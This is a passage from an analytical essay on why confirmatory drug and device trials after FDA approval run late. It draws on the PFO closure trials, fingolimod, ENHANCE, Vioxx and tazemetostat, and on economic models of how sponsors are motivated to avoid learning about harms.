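Enrolment in CLOSURE I, the first large trial, took five years. The manufacturer, NMT Medical, had planned for 1,600 patients. In April 2007, when just over 650 had enrolled, the FDA conditionally agreed to let it stop at about 800, according to DAIC's *NMT Medical Cleared to Revise PFO/TIA Study, Cuts Patient Enrollment in Half* (2007). The trial eventually enrolled 909. CardioExchange's *Achieving CLOSURE* (2012) quotes an editorial by the neurologist S. Claiborne Johnston, who estimated that about 80,000 people had a PFO closed with a device during the nine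 years before the results appeared. That is about 88 procedures for every patient in the trial, although not all of them were meant to prevent a stroke.

The trial found no significant benefit. Over two years, 5.5% of patients with the implant and 6.8% of those on drugs had a stroke, a brief stroke-like attack or a related death. The result was consistent with anything from a 55% reduction in risk to a 35% increase. With about 450 patients in each group and a control rate of 6.8%, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if the implant prevents nearly 60% of these events. A trial of the planned size would have had the same chance of detecting a reduction of about 45%.

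The patients who stayed out of the trial also differed from those who joined. Stackhouse, Goel and colleagues (2012), in *Off-Label Closure During CLOSURE Study*, compared the two groups at the Cleveland Clinic. While the clinic enrolled 33 patients in CLOSURE I, its doctors closed 100 PFOs off-label. The opening let a large amount of blood through in 58% of the off-label patients but only 25% of the trial patients. This suggests that doctors sent the patients they worried about most straight to the procedure, although the data come from a single hospital and some of the off-label patients could not have joined the trial because it excluded people over 60.

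Later evidence indicates that those patients had the most to gain. *Patent foramen ovale closure vs. medical therapy for cryptogenic stroke* (Ahmad, Howard and colleagues, 2018) pooled five randomised trials with 3,440 patients. Closure cut the risk of another stroke by about two-thirds overall. In the three trials that reported results by the size of the leak, closure reduced the risk by a similar amount for patients with a large leak, but not significantly for those with a small one. CLOSURE I may therefore have missed a real benefit partly because it enrolled too few of the patients most likely to benefit. Its implant, which is no longer in use, may also have been worse than later ones.

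### What happened when the FDA ended the limited approval

The second large trial, RESPECT, tested an implant called the Amplatzer PFO Occluder. The investigators enrolled 980 patients between 2003 and 2011, taking six years longer than planned. *AMPLATZER PFO Occluder for the Prevention of Recurrent Ischemic Stroke* (2016), a briefing for FDA advisers by the manufacturer, St. Jude Medical, blames the delay on doctors' belief in PFO closure, off-label use of other implants and the humanitarian exemption, under which about 9,700 of the devices were shipped.

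The exemption ended in 2006. Randhawa, Mehta and Dhar (2024), in *Percutaneous Patent Foramen Ovale Closure*, write that the FDA revoked it to increase recruitment into the randomised trials. St. Jude Medical gives only the legal ground, that the number of eligible patients exceeded the limit of 4,000 a year. Both accounts may be correct, since the FDA could have wanted to help the trials and used the limit as its legal ground.

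Enrolment in RESPECT then rose from 74 patients a year to 144. This is unusually direct evidence that access outside a trial slows recruitment, because the same trial was testing the same device before and after access changed. But other factors could also explain some of the rise. Drummond, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *AMPLATZER Patent Foramen Ovale (PFO) Occluder*, the FDA's own review, note that the manufacturer revised the trial's protocol several times, mainly to speed up enrolment. Trials also tend to recruit faster once more hospitals have joined. And the end of the exemption cut off the manufacturer's US sales of the device, which gave the company more reason to recruit quickly.

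The exemption should have taken few patients from the trial, because it covered only people who had had repeated strokes despite drug treatment. RESPECT accepted people after a first stroke, and only about one in ten of those who enrolled had had more than one. Either doctors used the device well beyond the terms of the exemption, or its availability persuaded them that the question was settled.

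Ending the exemption did not solve the problem, because off-label use of the other implants continued. In its 2009 *Top Things to Know*, a summary of an advisory issued with other medical societies, the American Heart Association still complained that enrolment lagged considerably despite frequent calls for doctors to take part.

When the RESPECT investigators first presented their results, 90 patients had left the control group early, compared with 48 in the device group, according to CardioExchange's *PFO Occluder Devices Don’t Get No RESPECT* (2012). Some control patients left because they wanted an implant outside the trial. Drummond and colleagues later put the figures at 92 and 52.

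The trial was due to stop after 25 strokes, and the implant would count as superior if at least 19 of them were in the control group. The control group had 16 and the implant group had 9, so the result fell three strokes short in a trial that well over a hundred people had dropped out of. Patients with the implant had also stayed in the trial longer, which gave them more time to have a stroke under observation. In an analysis that adjusted for this, the estimated reduction in risk was 50%, which was still not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

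St. Jude Medical reported that the patients who withdrew had more risk factors for stroke than those who stayed. If so, the trial probably understated the benefit, as in the high-risk example above. The FDA's reviewers were more cautious, pointing out that withdrawals outnumbered strokes by more than five to one and that no statistical method could fully make up for the missing data. By 2015, after longer follow-up, the count was 24 strokes to 18, a smaller relative difference than before.

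The FDA approved the device in October 2016, and trials published from 2017 onwards favoured closure. So the doctors who had believed in it were largely right about patients with a large leak. For patients with a small leak, the pooled trials still show no clear benefit, and closure raised the risk of an irregular heartbeat more than fourfold. With a faster trial, doctors could have known years earlier which patients to treat.

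None of these trials was strictly a postmarketing study, because the FDA had not fully approved any implant for this use. NMT Medical and its competitors needed a randomised trial to get full approval, as the FDA and its advisers confirmed in 2007, so they had a strong commercial reason to finish. Enrolment was still slow, which means that weak incentives cannot fully explain slow trials of products that patients can already get. Drug sponsors have had the same difficulty, including the maker of the liver drug obeticholic acid.

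### The lower dose of fingolimod

A sponsor's explanation is harder to judge when the product is fully on sale. Fingolimod, which Novartis sells as Gilenya, is a daily capsule for multiple sclerosis that cost $72,000 a year in 2017. When the FDA approved it in 2010, it told Novartis to test a lower dose, which might work as well with fewer side effects. Woloshin's team found that the trial was still unfinished more than six years later because of recruitment difficulties, although the company had reported $2.8 billion in sales. Novartis told Reuters Health that recruitment was slow because treatment of the disease had evolved, and that it expected results in the second half of 2018.

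The results appeared in August 2020. *Efficacy and Safety of 2 Fingolimod Doses vs Glatiramer Acetate* reports that the investigators planned for 1,996 patients but ended recruitment early. The three groups in the published comparison had 1,064 patients in total, according to MDedge's *Fingolimod vs glatiramer acetate relapsing remitting MS*. One group took the approved 0.5 mg dose of fingolimod, one took 0.25 mg, and the third injected an older drug, glatiramer acetate, every day.

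The trial's design helps explain why patients stayed away. A patient who wanted fingolimod could get the approved dose from her doctor. In the trial, she would be randomly assigned, with roughly equal odds, to that dose, half that dose or a daily injection. By then, two other oral drugs and a version of glatiramer acetate injected only three times a week were also on sale. The investigators thought these alternatives had probably slowed recruitment, which supports what Novartis had said in 2017.

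The approved dose reduced relapses by 40.7% compared with the injection. The lower dose reduced them by 14.6%, which was not statistically significant. MDedge's summary reasonably concludes that 0.5 mg is the best dose, but the evidence is weaker than it should be. The smaller sample had cut the trial's power to 44% for the lower dose, and the uncertainty ranges for the two doses overlapped. The investigators argued that even full recruitment would probably not have shown the lower dose to be better than the injection. But the FDA wanted to know whether patients could take less of the drug and do as well, and a larger trial would have answered that more firmly.

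The $2.8 billion shows that Novartis could afford more hospitals and recruiters, but it does not show that the company was insincere, and we can infer little from it about how many patients would have accepted the trial's terms. A different comparison might have attracted more of them. Comparing only the two doses, for instance, would have spared everyone the daily injection, although such a trial could have needed more patients to detect a small difference.

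### When the difficulty is real

Approval affects a trial's recruitment most when the trial needs the same patients who can now get the drug by prescription. If the drug is on sale for people with advanced cancer and the confirmatory trial enrols people at an earlier stage, those people still cannot easily get the drug outside the trial. The sponsor of such a trial has a weaker excuse for slow recruitment, unless doctors also prescribe the drug off-label for earlier-stage disease.

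A sponsor can also recruit in other countries, where a drug approved in the United States may not be available for years. But the FDA wants enough American participants, so the sponsor cannot move the whole trial abroad.

If a trial is already full when the FDA approves the drug, slow recruitment cannot explain a late result, but control patients can still drop out. Enrolment in RESPECT closed in December 2011, and the number of control patients who had dropped out rose from 92 in May 2012 to 145 in August 2015.

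Recruitment is hardest for rare diseases. The rare sarcoma mentioned earlier has about 334 eligible patients, so a trial of 100 people would need to enrol nearly a third of them. If half preferred to get the drug by prescription, the trial would need 60% of the rest. Spending more on recruitment would not increase the number of eligible patients. Sponsors sometimes avoid the problem by running trials without a control group, which removes the risk of being assigned a placebo but makes it harder to tell whether the drug or the natural course of the disease produced the result.

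It helps to check whether enrolment was already slow before approval, and whether the sponsor responded. In RESPECT, the manufacturer kept revising the protocol to bring in more patients. The Tavneos safety study has almost no patients, which could be because the disease is rare or because the sponsor is reluctant, and enrolment figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

### What the sponsor controls

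A sponsor cannot make patients volunteer, but it decides how many hospitals take part, what it pays them for each patient, how much travel it reimburses and, with the FDA's agreement, what the control group receives. Suppose a trial needs 300 patients and each of its 50 hospitals enrolls one every five months. Enrollment then takes 30 months. If approval halves each hospital's rate, enrollment takes 60 months. The sponsor could restore the original schedule by opening another 50 hospitals, if they have suitable patients.

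Whether the sponsor will add hospitals depends on the calculation in the previous section. A year's delay was worth $60 million to the sponsor of the stronger drug, so a 30-month delay is worth $150 million. That sponsor would have to pay for the extra hospitals and also give up the $150 million. Approval makes recruitment harder and removes the sponsor's financial reason to overcome the difficulty. A company can then truthfully report that recruitment is difficult while spending much less on it than it would have before approval.

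The FDA has long been able to withdraw an accelerated approval if the sponsor fails to run the confirmatory trial with due diligence. Diligence includes providing resources, monitoring progress and changing the study design so that the trial finishes on time, according to FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025). By that standard, slow recruitment is an excuse only if the sponsor has tried to speed it up.

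Insurers could also help by refusing to pay for unproven implants except within a randomised trial, as Johnston proposed in his editorial on CLOSURE I. He estimated that if only half of the 80,000 procedures were meant to prevent strokes, that half had cost $400 million. Such a rule would probably speed up enrolment, but it would leave patients who cannot or will not join a trial without the treatment, which is hard to defend for a fatal disease with no alternative.

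### Filling the trial before approval

The FDA prefers that sponsors recruit patients before the drug goes on sale, and the 2022 law lets it require that the trial already be under way. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reported that Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer centre, said he would refuse accelerated approval even to a drug that appeared safe and effective if its trial had not started. He said this before the agency had issued guidance on what "under way" meant.

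The agency set out its approach in a draft, the FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), published that January. It generally intends to treat a trial as under way if three conditions hold:

- the target completion date is consistent with diligent work;
- the sponsor's progress and plans give enough assurance that the trial will finish on time;
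- enrolment has begun.

The FDA intends to look at how fast patients are joining, how many hospitals are active and how many more will open, so signing up a first patient is not enough. Sponsors should propose benchmarks for these measures and provide the resources to meet them. If a sponsor misses a benchmark, the FDA will consider the sponsor's explanation before deciding on approval.

The FDA may require full enrolment before approval if it expects enrolling or keeping patients to be especially hard once the drug is on sale. When the trial and the approval cover the same patients, it also advises sponsors to complete all or much of their enrolment before approval and to recruit Americans early. Early enrolment addresses the cause of the problem, because patients join while the trial is still their main way to get the drug. It also delays the sponsor's revenue until the hospitals have filled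 their trial places.

Requiring confirmatory trials to be underway before approval burdens patients, who must wait longer for a drug that may work, and small companies with nothing else to sell. The FDA allows exceptions for some rare diseases, if the sponsor justifies them, and for trials that depend on a future event such as an outbreak. *US FDA weighs in on timing of confirmatory trials* (Serebrov, 2025) reports that what counts as "underway" has especially troubled sponsors working on ultra-rare diseases. These exceptions are sensible, but they loosen the rule for the trials that are hardest to fill after approval.

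The guidance still appears to be a draft in December 2026. When it came out, the law firm Gibson Dunn wrote that it was uncertain whether the FDA would finalise it under the incoming Trump administration, but that the agency generally follows its draft guidance in practice. The guidance is not binding, whether draft or final. The FDA's power under the 2022 law does not depend on it, although the agency still largely decides case by case how many patients must have joined a study before approval.

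## Why sponsors fear what a finished study may show

In the earlier example, the threat of removal was needed mostly to offset the risk that the trial would fail, and only slightly to offset its cost. A bad result can force the sponsor to add a warning to the label, strengthen lawsuits by patients who have already taken the drug, or end sales. An unfinished study leaves the label and sales unchanged.

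A sponsor that would rather not know what a safety study would show can leave the study unstarted, run one that is unlikely to find harm, or finish the study and hold back the result. The FDA can see from its own records that a study has not begun. Spotting a weak design takes an expert, and proof that a company delayed a result usually comes from its internal documents.

### When liability makes a company learn

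Courts mostly apply one of two rules when a product hurts someone. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines when these rules lead a company to find out how dangerous its product is.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a drug has a side effect that will do $100 million of harm to future patients, and that regular blood tests would prevent the harm but cost the sponsor $20 million. A sponsor that doesn't know whether the side effect exists won't pay for the tests, because the expected harm is only $10 million. If it runs a study first, it pays for the tests only if the study finds the side effect, so their expected cost is $2 million. The study therefore saves $8 million on average, before its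 own cost. Under strict liability the sponsor gets the whole saving, because it would otherwise have paid for the harm. It therefore runs the study whenever the study costs less than $8 million, which is also when the study benefits society.

*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises Shavell's general result that strict liability leads companies both to learn the right amount and to take the right care. The result applies to a company that has no insurance, cares only about its average payoff and can pay for all the harm, provided the courts can trace that harm to the product.

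Courts often cannot trace side effects to the drug that caused them. A heart attack in a 60-year-old looks the same whether or not a drug caused it, and sometimes only a large study can show that the drug raised the risk. If courts trace 30% of the harm to the sponsor, not knowing about the risk costs the sponsor $3 million on average instead of $10 million, and the study is worth only $1 million to it.

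The study can also help past patients recover damages. Suppose that, if the side effect exists, they have already suffered another $100 million of harm, and that a finished study would raise the share of harm courts can trace to the drug from 30% to 90%. The study then adds an expected $6 million in damages for past harm, which the sponsor can no longer prevent. Overall, the study leaves the sponsor $5 million worse off, so the sponsor would refuse it even if someone else paid for it. This problem hardly exists before approval, when the only past patients are those who took part in trials.

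Under negligence, the sponsor's incentive to run the study depends on what the court considers. If the court considers only whether the company took reasonable care given what it knew, the ignorant sponsor owes nothing, because few courts would expect it to spend $20 million to avoid an expected $10 million of harm. Learning the truth would cost it $2 million on average in blood tests, so it is better off not running the study. If the court also considers whether the company should have run the study, the ignorant sponsor again faces the $10 million, and the study is worth $8 million. Shavell concluded that only some versions of the negligence rule lead companies to learn the right amount. US lawsuits over drug side effects usually turn on whether the maker warned of risks that it knew or should have known about, so the incentive depends heavily on how strictly courts read "should have known".

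Insurance weakens the incentive further. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that a risk-averse company that can buy fairly priced insurance may prefer not to know its risks, even when the information is free. It pays an average premium while uninformed but a high one if it learns bad news. This probably matters more for a small company with one drug than for a large manufacturer.

### Tests designed to reveal little

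*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) models a company that wants to postpone a regulator's decision, and applies the model to drug recalls. The company would keep the drug on sale longer than the regulator would, because it does not bear all the harm a bad drug causes. It cannot pay the regulator to wait and must disclose whatever it learns, but it chooses what to test, how precisely and when.

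A simplified version shows why a weak test can be useful to the company. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 60% chance that a drug is dangerous and will withdraw it if that chance is above 50%. With no test, the drug goes. A perfect test would save it 40% of the time. The company does better with a test that never raises a false alarm but catches only a third of dangerous drugs. That test gives an alarm 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the chance that the drug is dangerous falls to

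0.4 / (0.4 + 0.4) = 50%

The regulator then has no reason to prefer withdrawal, so the drug stays. The company keeps its drug on the market four times out of five, twice as often as it would with a perfect test. The regulator is no better off than if it had withdrawn the drug at the start, because half of the drugs that pass are dangerous.

If the regulator's initial suspicion had been 40%, the company would have run no test. The same motive can therefore lead a company to do nothing while suspicion of its drug is low and to run a weak study once the drug is in danger. In the full model, news about the drug arrives over time, and the company releases just enough information to keep the regulator from acting. Orlov and colleagues call this "pipetting".

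The model's results are more hopeful if the company and the regulator agree that a clearly dangerous drug should be withdrawn. The company can then credibly promise to reveal everything later, and the regulator gains by waiting. As bad news accumulates, the company eventually runs a highly informative test and voluntarily recalls the drug if the test confirms the problem. Orlov and colleagues also expect companies to hand some trials to outside contractors to commit themselves to future testing. They predict that these trials will be more informative than in-house ones but will come later.

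The paper offers only anecdotal evidence that drug companies behave this way. It also assumes that a company can freely choose its test, whereas the FDA usually has a say in the design of a study it has required. Companies have more freedom with medical devices, because they can propose their own method of monitoring and the FDA asks only for the information it needs.

A company can design a safety trial that is unlikely to detect harm. A trial that gives a drug to 500 people has about a 39% chance of including at least one case of a side effect that affects one in a thousand, compared with 95% for a trial of 3,000. A company can also leave out the patients most at risk. But small, short trials are cheaper and easier to recruit for, so a weak design alone is poor evidence that a company hoped to find nothing.

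### Why efficient regulation can discourage testing

Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, found that a better regulator can make companies less willing to investigate. A company in their model divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it may do. Once the product is on sale, the regulator can investigate too. It can ban the product, or allow it and impose a fine that goes to consumers. A fine requires proof of harm, but the rules may let the regulator ban a product without proof.

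Suppose a product brings consumers $100 million in benefits and the company $100 million in profit. Society gains from its sale if it does less than $200 million of harm. The harm is either $50 million or $400 million, and nobody yet knows which.

In the first case, the harm is probably small, with only a 10% chance that it is $400 million. The expected harm is $85 million, so an efficient regulator leaves the product on sale while the truth is unknown. A company that investigates keeps its product 90% of the time and expects at most $90 million. If it does not investigate, and the regulator discovers the truth 40% of the time, it expects

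0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 100 = $96 million

Knowledge can only bring the company a fine or a ban, so it doesn't look.

In the second case, the chance of $400 million of harm is 75%. The expected harm is $312.5 million, so an efficient regulator bans the product unless someone shows that the harm is small. The company seems to have a good reason to investigate, since the evidence might save its product. With no fines, it would expect $25 million if it learned the truth and only $10 million if it left the investigation to the regulator.

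But the regulator in the model cares about consumers and ignores company profits. If it discovers that the harm is only $50 million, consumers gain $50 million from having the product, while society as a whole gains $150 million. The regulator therefore investigates too little. Letting it fine the company its whole profit solves this by raising the gain for consumers to $150 million. But the company then earns nothing even when the evidence is good, so again it has no reason to investigate.

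In the second case, the regulator can get the company to investigate by making worse decisions of its own. It can keep the power to ban without proof but take less than the full profit in fines and, in some cases, investigate less itself. The company can then gain by showing that its product is fairly safe. When the expected harm is smaller than the benefit to consumers, as in the first case, no combination of fines, bans and investigation budgets in the model gets the company to investigate. In simulations, Figueroa and colleagues found that even at somewhat higher levels of expected harm, the regulator's worse decisions hurt society more than the company's investigation helps it.

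The model is useful for thinking about approval, although it does not describe drug regulation exactly. In the model, the company investigates before the product goes on sale, its results are always public, and nobody can make the product safer once the harm is known, though a fine can stand in for measures such as warning labels. A company that cannot sell without proof has a strong incentive to produce it, and in the model it may even test too much. Accelerated approval instead puts the sponsor close to the first case, because the FDA has judged the drug worth having on the evidence so far and will leave it on sale while the question is open.

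### Penalties for not knowing

The model fines only companies whose harm is known. Fining companies that have not found out, because their study is missing, can give them a reason to investigate. In the first case above, the company lost $6 million on average by learning the truth, so it would investigate if the penalty exceeded $6 million plus the cost of the investigation. In the second case, where it earned nothing either way, the penalty would only have to exceed the cost of the investigation. Removing a drug because its trial is late also penalizes the company for not finding out.

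A legal duty to test has a similar effect in court. It makes it easier to prove that a sponsor should have known about a risk, because a sponsor that skipped a required study cannot easily argue that a reasonable company would have done the same. The 2007 law that let the FDA order safety studies created such a duty, with deadlines and fines. Whether the fines are large enough compared with a drug's profits is a separate question.

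A duty to test does less to prevent the other two behaviours. The company in Orlov's model would comply by running a weak test, so the duty has to specify how many patients the sponsor must enrol, for how long and with what comparison group. It also needs a deadline for publishing the result, to prevent delay. A penalty for not knowing will sometimes punish a sponsor that tried honestly to recruit patients and failed. This is a reason to allow exceptions, but it also gives reluctant sponsors grounds to dispute the penalty.

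### Weak drugs and slow trials

If sponsors fear bad results, those with the most reason to fear them should be slowest to finish their studies. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on this. It follows 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval from the FDA between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, 102 had converted to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The main analysis covers the 102 conversions, which took a median of 3.1 years.

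The team scored each drug's benefit on a European Society for Medical Oncology scale that accounts for survival, side effects and quality of life. They also noted which drugs carried a boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

| Feature of the drug or trial | Median years to conversion if present | If absent |
|---|---|---|
| Low benefit in the trial behind the first approval | 3.8 | 2.4 |
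| Boxed warning at first approval | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Priority review by the FDA | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Confirmatory trial under way at first approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| High benefit in the confirmatory trial | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Longer survival in the confirmatory trial | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Better quality of life in the confirmatory trial | 2.3 | 4.2 |

The first two rows are consistent with sponsors acting on their fears. A sponsor whose drug did little in its first trial has reason to expect little from the next one, and a sponsor whose drug already has a serious warning may expect to find more harm. These sponsors also gain most from each year of delay. Both gaps remained after adding the 30 withdrawn uses: 3.8 years with low initial benefit versus 2.6 without, and 4.6 years with a boxed warning versus 3.0 without.

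There are other explanations. A trial of a very effective drug can finish sooner because it needs fewer patients or less time to detect a large effect. Doctors and patients may be keener to join a trial of a promising drug and warier of one with a boxed warning. The FDA may also act faster on a drug it considers important. Trials of weaker drugs may have started later, and the biggest gap in the table is between trials that were under way at approval and those that were not. Tibau and colleagues compared one feature at a time, so their figures cannot separate these causes. They also did not correct for making about twenty comparisons, so the result for low initial benefit (p = 0.03) is less secure than the one for boxed warnings (p < 0.001).

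The response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrank, was not significantly related to the time to conversion. This counts against the idea that sponsors slow down in response to early results, because sponsors knew the response rate, which was the main measure in 84% of the first trials. The number of warnings on the label was not significantly related to the time to conversion either. However, the analysis leaves out the 34 uses still awaiting conversion, which include some of the slowest trials, and this may hide part of any effect.

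I think the study is weak evidence that sponsors fear bad results. In Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be 'cautionary sign'*, Tibau said that long delays should warn patients and doctors of limited benefit. The study supports that advice much better, and the advice applies whatever causes the delay.

### The delayed ENHANCE results

Emails and slides sometimes show what a company was thinking, which statistics on timing cannot do. Ezetimibe lowers cholesterol by blocking its absorption in the gut. Merck and Schering-Plough sold it alone as Zetia and, combined with the older drug simvastatin, as Vytorin. Their ENHANCE trial tested whether the combination slowed the build-up of plaque in the neck arteries more than simvastatin alone did, in 720 people with inherited high cholesterol. The trial ended in April 2006, and the companies released the first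 results 21 months later, on 14 January 2008.

LDL, or "bad", cholesterol fell by 58% with Vytorin and 41% with simvastatin, but the two groups' arteries did not differ significantly. Vytorin cost about twice as much as simvastatin ($112 a month compared with $55 at one Iowa pharmacy). According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Senator Grassley asks Merck, Schering-Plough additional questions about Vytorin Study* (2008), the federal government had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for Vytorin since the trial ended.

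The companies blamed the delay on the quality of the ultrasound images. KFF Health News' *Merck, Schering-Plough Offer Explanation for Delay in Release of Vytorin Study Results* reports that they raised concerns about the images in late 2005, before the trial was over. They then planned a new analysis and set up two panels of outside experts. In January 2007, one expert told them the problems were similar to those in other studies, but they kept to the plan. They said nobody at either company knew which patients had taken which drug, or whether the result was good or bad, until 31 December 2007.

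The trial's lead investigator, John Kastelein, objected to further delay. In July 2007, he wrote to a Schering-Plough executive after hearing that the company would not present the results at that year's American Heart Association meeting. The company wanted to wait for two more measurements, which would take the analysis into 2008. Kastelein called the measurements completely unvalidated, saw no reason to include them, and warned the executive that "you will be seen as a company that tries to hide something". Schering-Plough replied that the emails were out of context and that it had settled Kastelein's complaints long before, according to Fierce Pharma's *Congress*. Merck said the data were complex and hard to interpret.

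The companies also planned to change the trial's main measure. Pink Sheet's *Vytorin trial receives House scrutiny* reports that they dropped the plan on 11 December 2007, the same day a House committee asked them to explain it.

It is still uncertain whether the companies were delaying a result they already knew. Senator Charles Grassley suspected that their statisticians could have worked it out without knowing which patients took the added drug. That is possible in principle. If arteries across the whole trial thicken at about the rate earlier studies found for simvastatin alone, the added drug is probably doing little. But such an estimate would be rough, and poor images would make it rougher. Fierce Pharma's *Schering checked raw Enhance data* relays a newspaper report that Schering-Plough statisticians reviewed some data before the trial was complete, but the report does not establish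 what they concluded.

Investors sued, alleging that Schering-Plough knew the result, or recklessly disregarded it, well before the official unblinding. The companies settled the cases for $688 million. BLB&G's *In re Schering-Plough Corporation/ENHANCE Securities Litigation*, written by the investors' lawyers, says the companies settled only after the court had refused to rule for them without a trial. The settlements did not establish that the allegation was true. The companies had earlier paid states $5.4 million to end the states' investigation, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck's Vytorin Litigation Saga Ends With $688 Million Securities Class Action Settlements*. The heaviest penalty for the delay therefore came from lawsuits by shareholders who had lost money, which a company without public shareholders would not have faced. In a related settlement, Merck agreed that for three years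 it would tell a board committee about any trial whose results it had not reported within 12 months.

The result proved a poor guide to the drug's value. In IMPROVE-IT, a later trial of about 18,000 patients, adding ezetimibe to simvastatin modestly reduced heart attacks and strokes.

### The heart trial that Merck did not run

Merck considered a safety study of its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, but never started it. The FDA approved the drug in 1999. Merck had designed a trial called VIGOR to show that rofecoxib was gentler on the stomach than the older painkiller naproxen. In March 2000, the trial found more heart attacks among the patients on rofecoxib. Merck said the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. A trial without naproxen, designed to count heart attacks, could have tested that explanation.

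Merck's senior research and marketing executives met in May 2000 to consider such a trial and decided against it, the New York Times reported in November 2004, citing internal company documents. The company's scientists doubted that a trial of up to 50,000 patients was possible. A slide for the meeting listed commercial reasons against it: there was no compelling marketing need for the study, its data would arrive too late for the critical period, and it would send an unfavourable message. Merck was then competing with a rival painkiller, Celebrex.

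Merck maintained that it had acted responsibly. It pointed to other trials in which patients on rofecoxib had no more heart attacks than those on a placebo, and said it was continuing to track heart problems in long trials it was running for other purposes. One of those trials, which tested whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, settled the question in September 2004, when it showed about twice as many heart attacks and strokes with the drug as with a placebo. Merck, which was selling about $2.5 billion of rofecoxib a year, withdrew it worldwide within days.

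The slide is stronger evidence of motive than anything in the ENHANCE emails because it lists the study's commercial disadvantages in the company's own words. But the scientists also had a real objection, and we can't tell from the record which consideration decided the matter. Merck avoided the trial, but the answer emerged anyway, after more than four years of sales. In 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the US injury claims. A shareholder suit, *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*, was still before a federal court in 2015 (Chesler, 2015).

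### Tazemetostat

A confirmatory trial can quickly end a product, as happened more recently with tazemetostat, which the French company Ipsen sold as Tazverik. The drug received accelerated approval in 2020 for two cancers, epithelioid sarcoma and follicular lymphoma. The confirmatory trial for the lymphoma, SYMPHONY-1, gave all patients two standard drugs and added tazemetostat for some of them.

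By 6 March 2026, 18 of the 318 patients on tazemetostat (5.7%) had developed a new blood cancer or a related disorder, compared with none in the control group, according to the FDA. Three of the 18 had died. The agency had known of the risk in 2020, when the rate was 1.7%. The independent committee monitoring the trial's data advised that the risks might outweigh the benefits, and on 9 March Ipsen withdrew the drug from all its markets. Ipsen called the outcome "extremely disappointing" and said that patients' safety remained the priority.

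The company lost both approved uses, although the trial concerned only one of them. The danger had appeared in patients who took tazemetostat with two other drugs, and it is less clear how large the risk was for sarcoma patients. A sponsor deciding whether to continue a safety study or confirmatory trial therefore has to consider all its revenue from the drug, including sales for uses the study does not cover. That revenue was small for a company of Ipsen's size, and Ipsen said it did not expect the withdrawal to affect its financial forecasts, but a company with only one product would have had much more to fear.

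Ipsen had opened the trial at 229 sites in 15 countries, and it acted within days of the FDA's latest count. It also had little room to delay, because an independent committee was monitoring the data during the trial. In ENHANCE, the sponsors held the data themselves and decided when the analysis was ready.

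## Why regulators seldom remove a drug that patients use

Ipsen withdrew tazemetostat within days of a clear finding of harm. An unfinished study produces no such finding, so the FDA has to decide whether lateness alone justifies taking a medicine away from people who use it, and it has almost always decided against removal.

In late 1998, the consumer group Public Citizen surveyed the FDA medical officers who assess new drugs, and some doubted that the agency would withdraw a drug after approving it. Public Citizen's *The Drug Industry's Performance in Finishing Postmarketing Research (Phase IV) Studies* quotes one who asked what recourse the FDA had against sponsors that did the studies badly, and added, "It's tough to pull a drug." Another wrote that the agency gives up its most powerful weapon, the refusal of approval, and that withdrawal is "extremely unlikely" even when a problem is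 very serious. A third recalled a director who approved a drug for an unstudied use, on the promise of a later trial, because he expected the company to go over the reviewers' heads to Congress. The officers said that the FDA had approved 28 drugs in the previous three years only because it could require further studies.

Public Citizen campaigns for stricter regulation and chose which comments to print, so the comments don't show how many reviewers agreed. But even Public Citizen doubted that removing drugs over unfinished studies would serve patients, and asked Congress for large fines instead. Congress authorised fines in 2007. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* (Salcher-Konrad, Naci and Davis, 2020) gives the maximum as $250,000, and the law lets the total rise to $10 million if a violation continues. For the sponsor in the earlier example, $10 million is a sixth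 of what the trial would cost, so withdrawal is still the only penalty large enough to influence sponsors.

### Who can testify

Suppose 1,000 people with a deadly disease take a drug that does nothing against it and has dangerous side effects. After two years, 380 of them are alive, compared with the 400 who would have been alive without the drug. The drug has killed 20 people, but nobody can tell them apart from the other 600 who died.

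The 380 survivors are easy to find, and many of them will credit the drug. If the FDA proposes to withdraw it, they and their doctors can write letters, call their representatives in Congress and speak at hearings. The families of the 20 do not know they have anything to complain about. Only a controlled trial could reveal those deaths, and the sponsor has not finished it.

### What a missing result tells the regulator

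A late trial does little to change the FDA's original judgement that a drug is worth having. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a drug brings patients a benefit worth $100 million a year, and a 30% chance that it does them $50 million of harm. On average it is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = $55 million a year

A regulator that removes the drug because the trial is late gives up that $55 million.

Lateness may itself be evidence against a drug, judging by the figures from Tibau's team on slow conversions. If sponsors of harmful drugs were late 60% of the time and sponsors of good drugs 30% of the time, a late trial would lower the chance that the drug is good from 70% to 54%. The drug would still be worth about $31 million a year. A regulator considering only this drug should therefore leave it on sale, and the sponsor can work that out too.

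### The cost of undoing an approval

Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study a regulator that can learn what an activity does only by allowing it, and then has to bear a cost to stop it. In simplified form, let θ be the yearly benefit to society, which is negative if the activity does harm, n the number of years left and k the cost of undoing it. The regulator stops the activity only if

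−nθ > k

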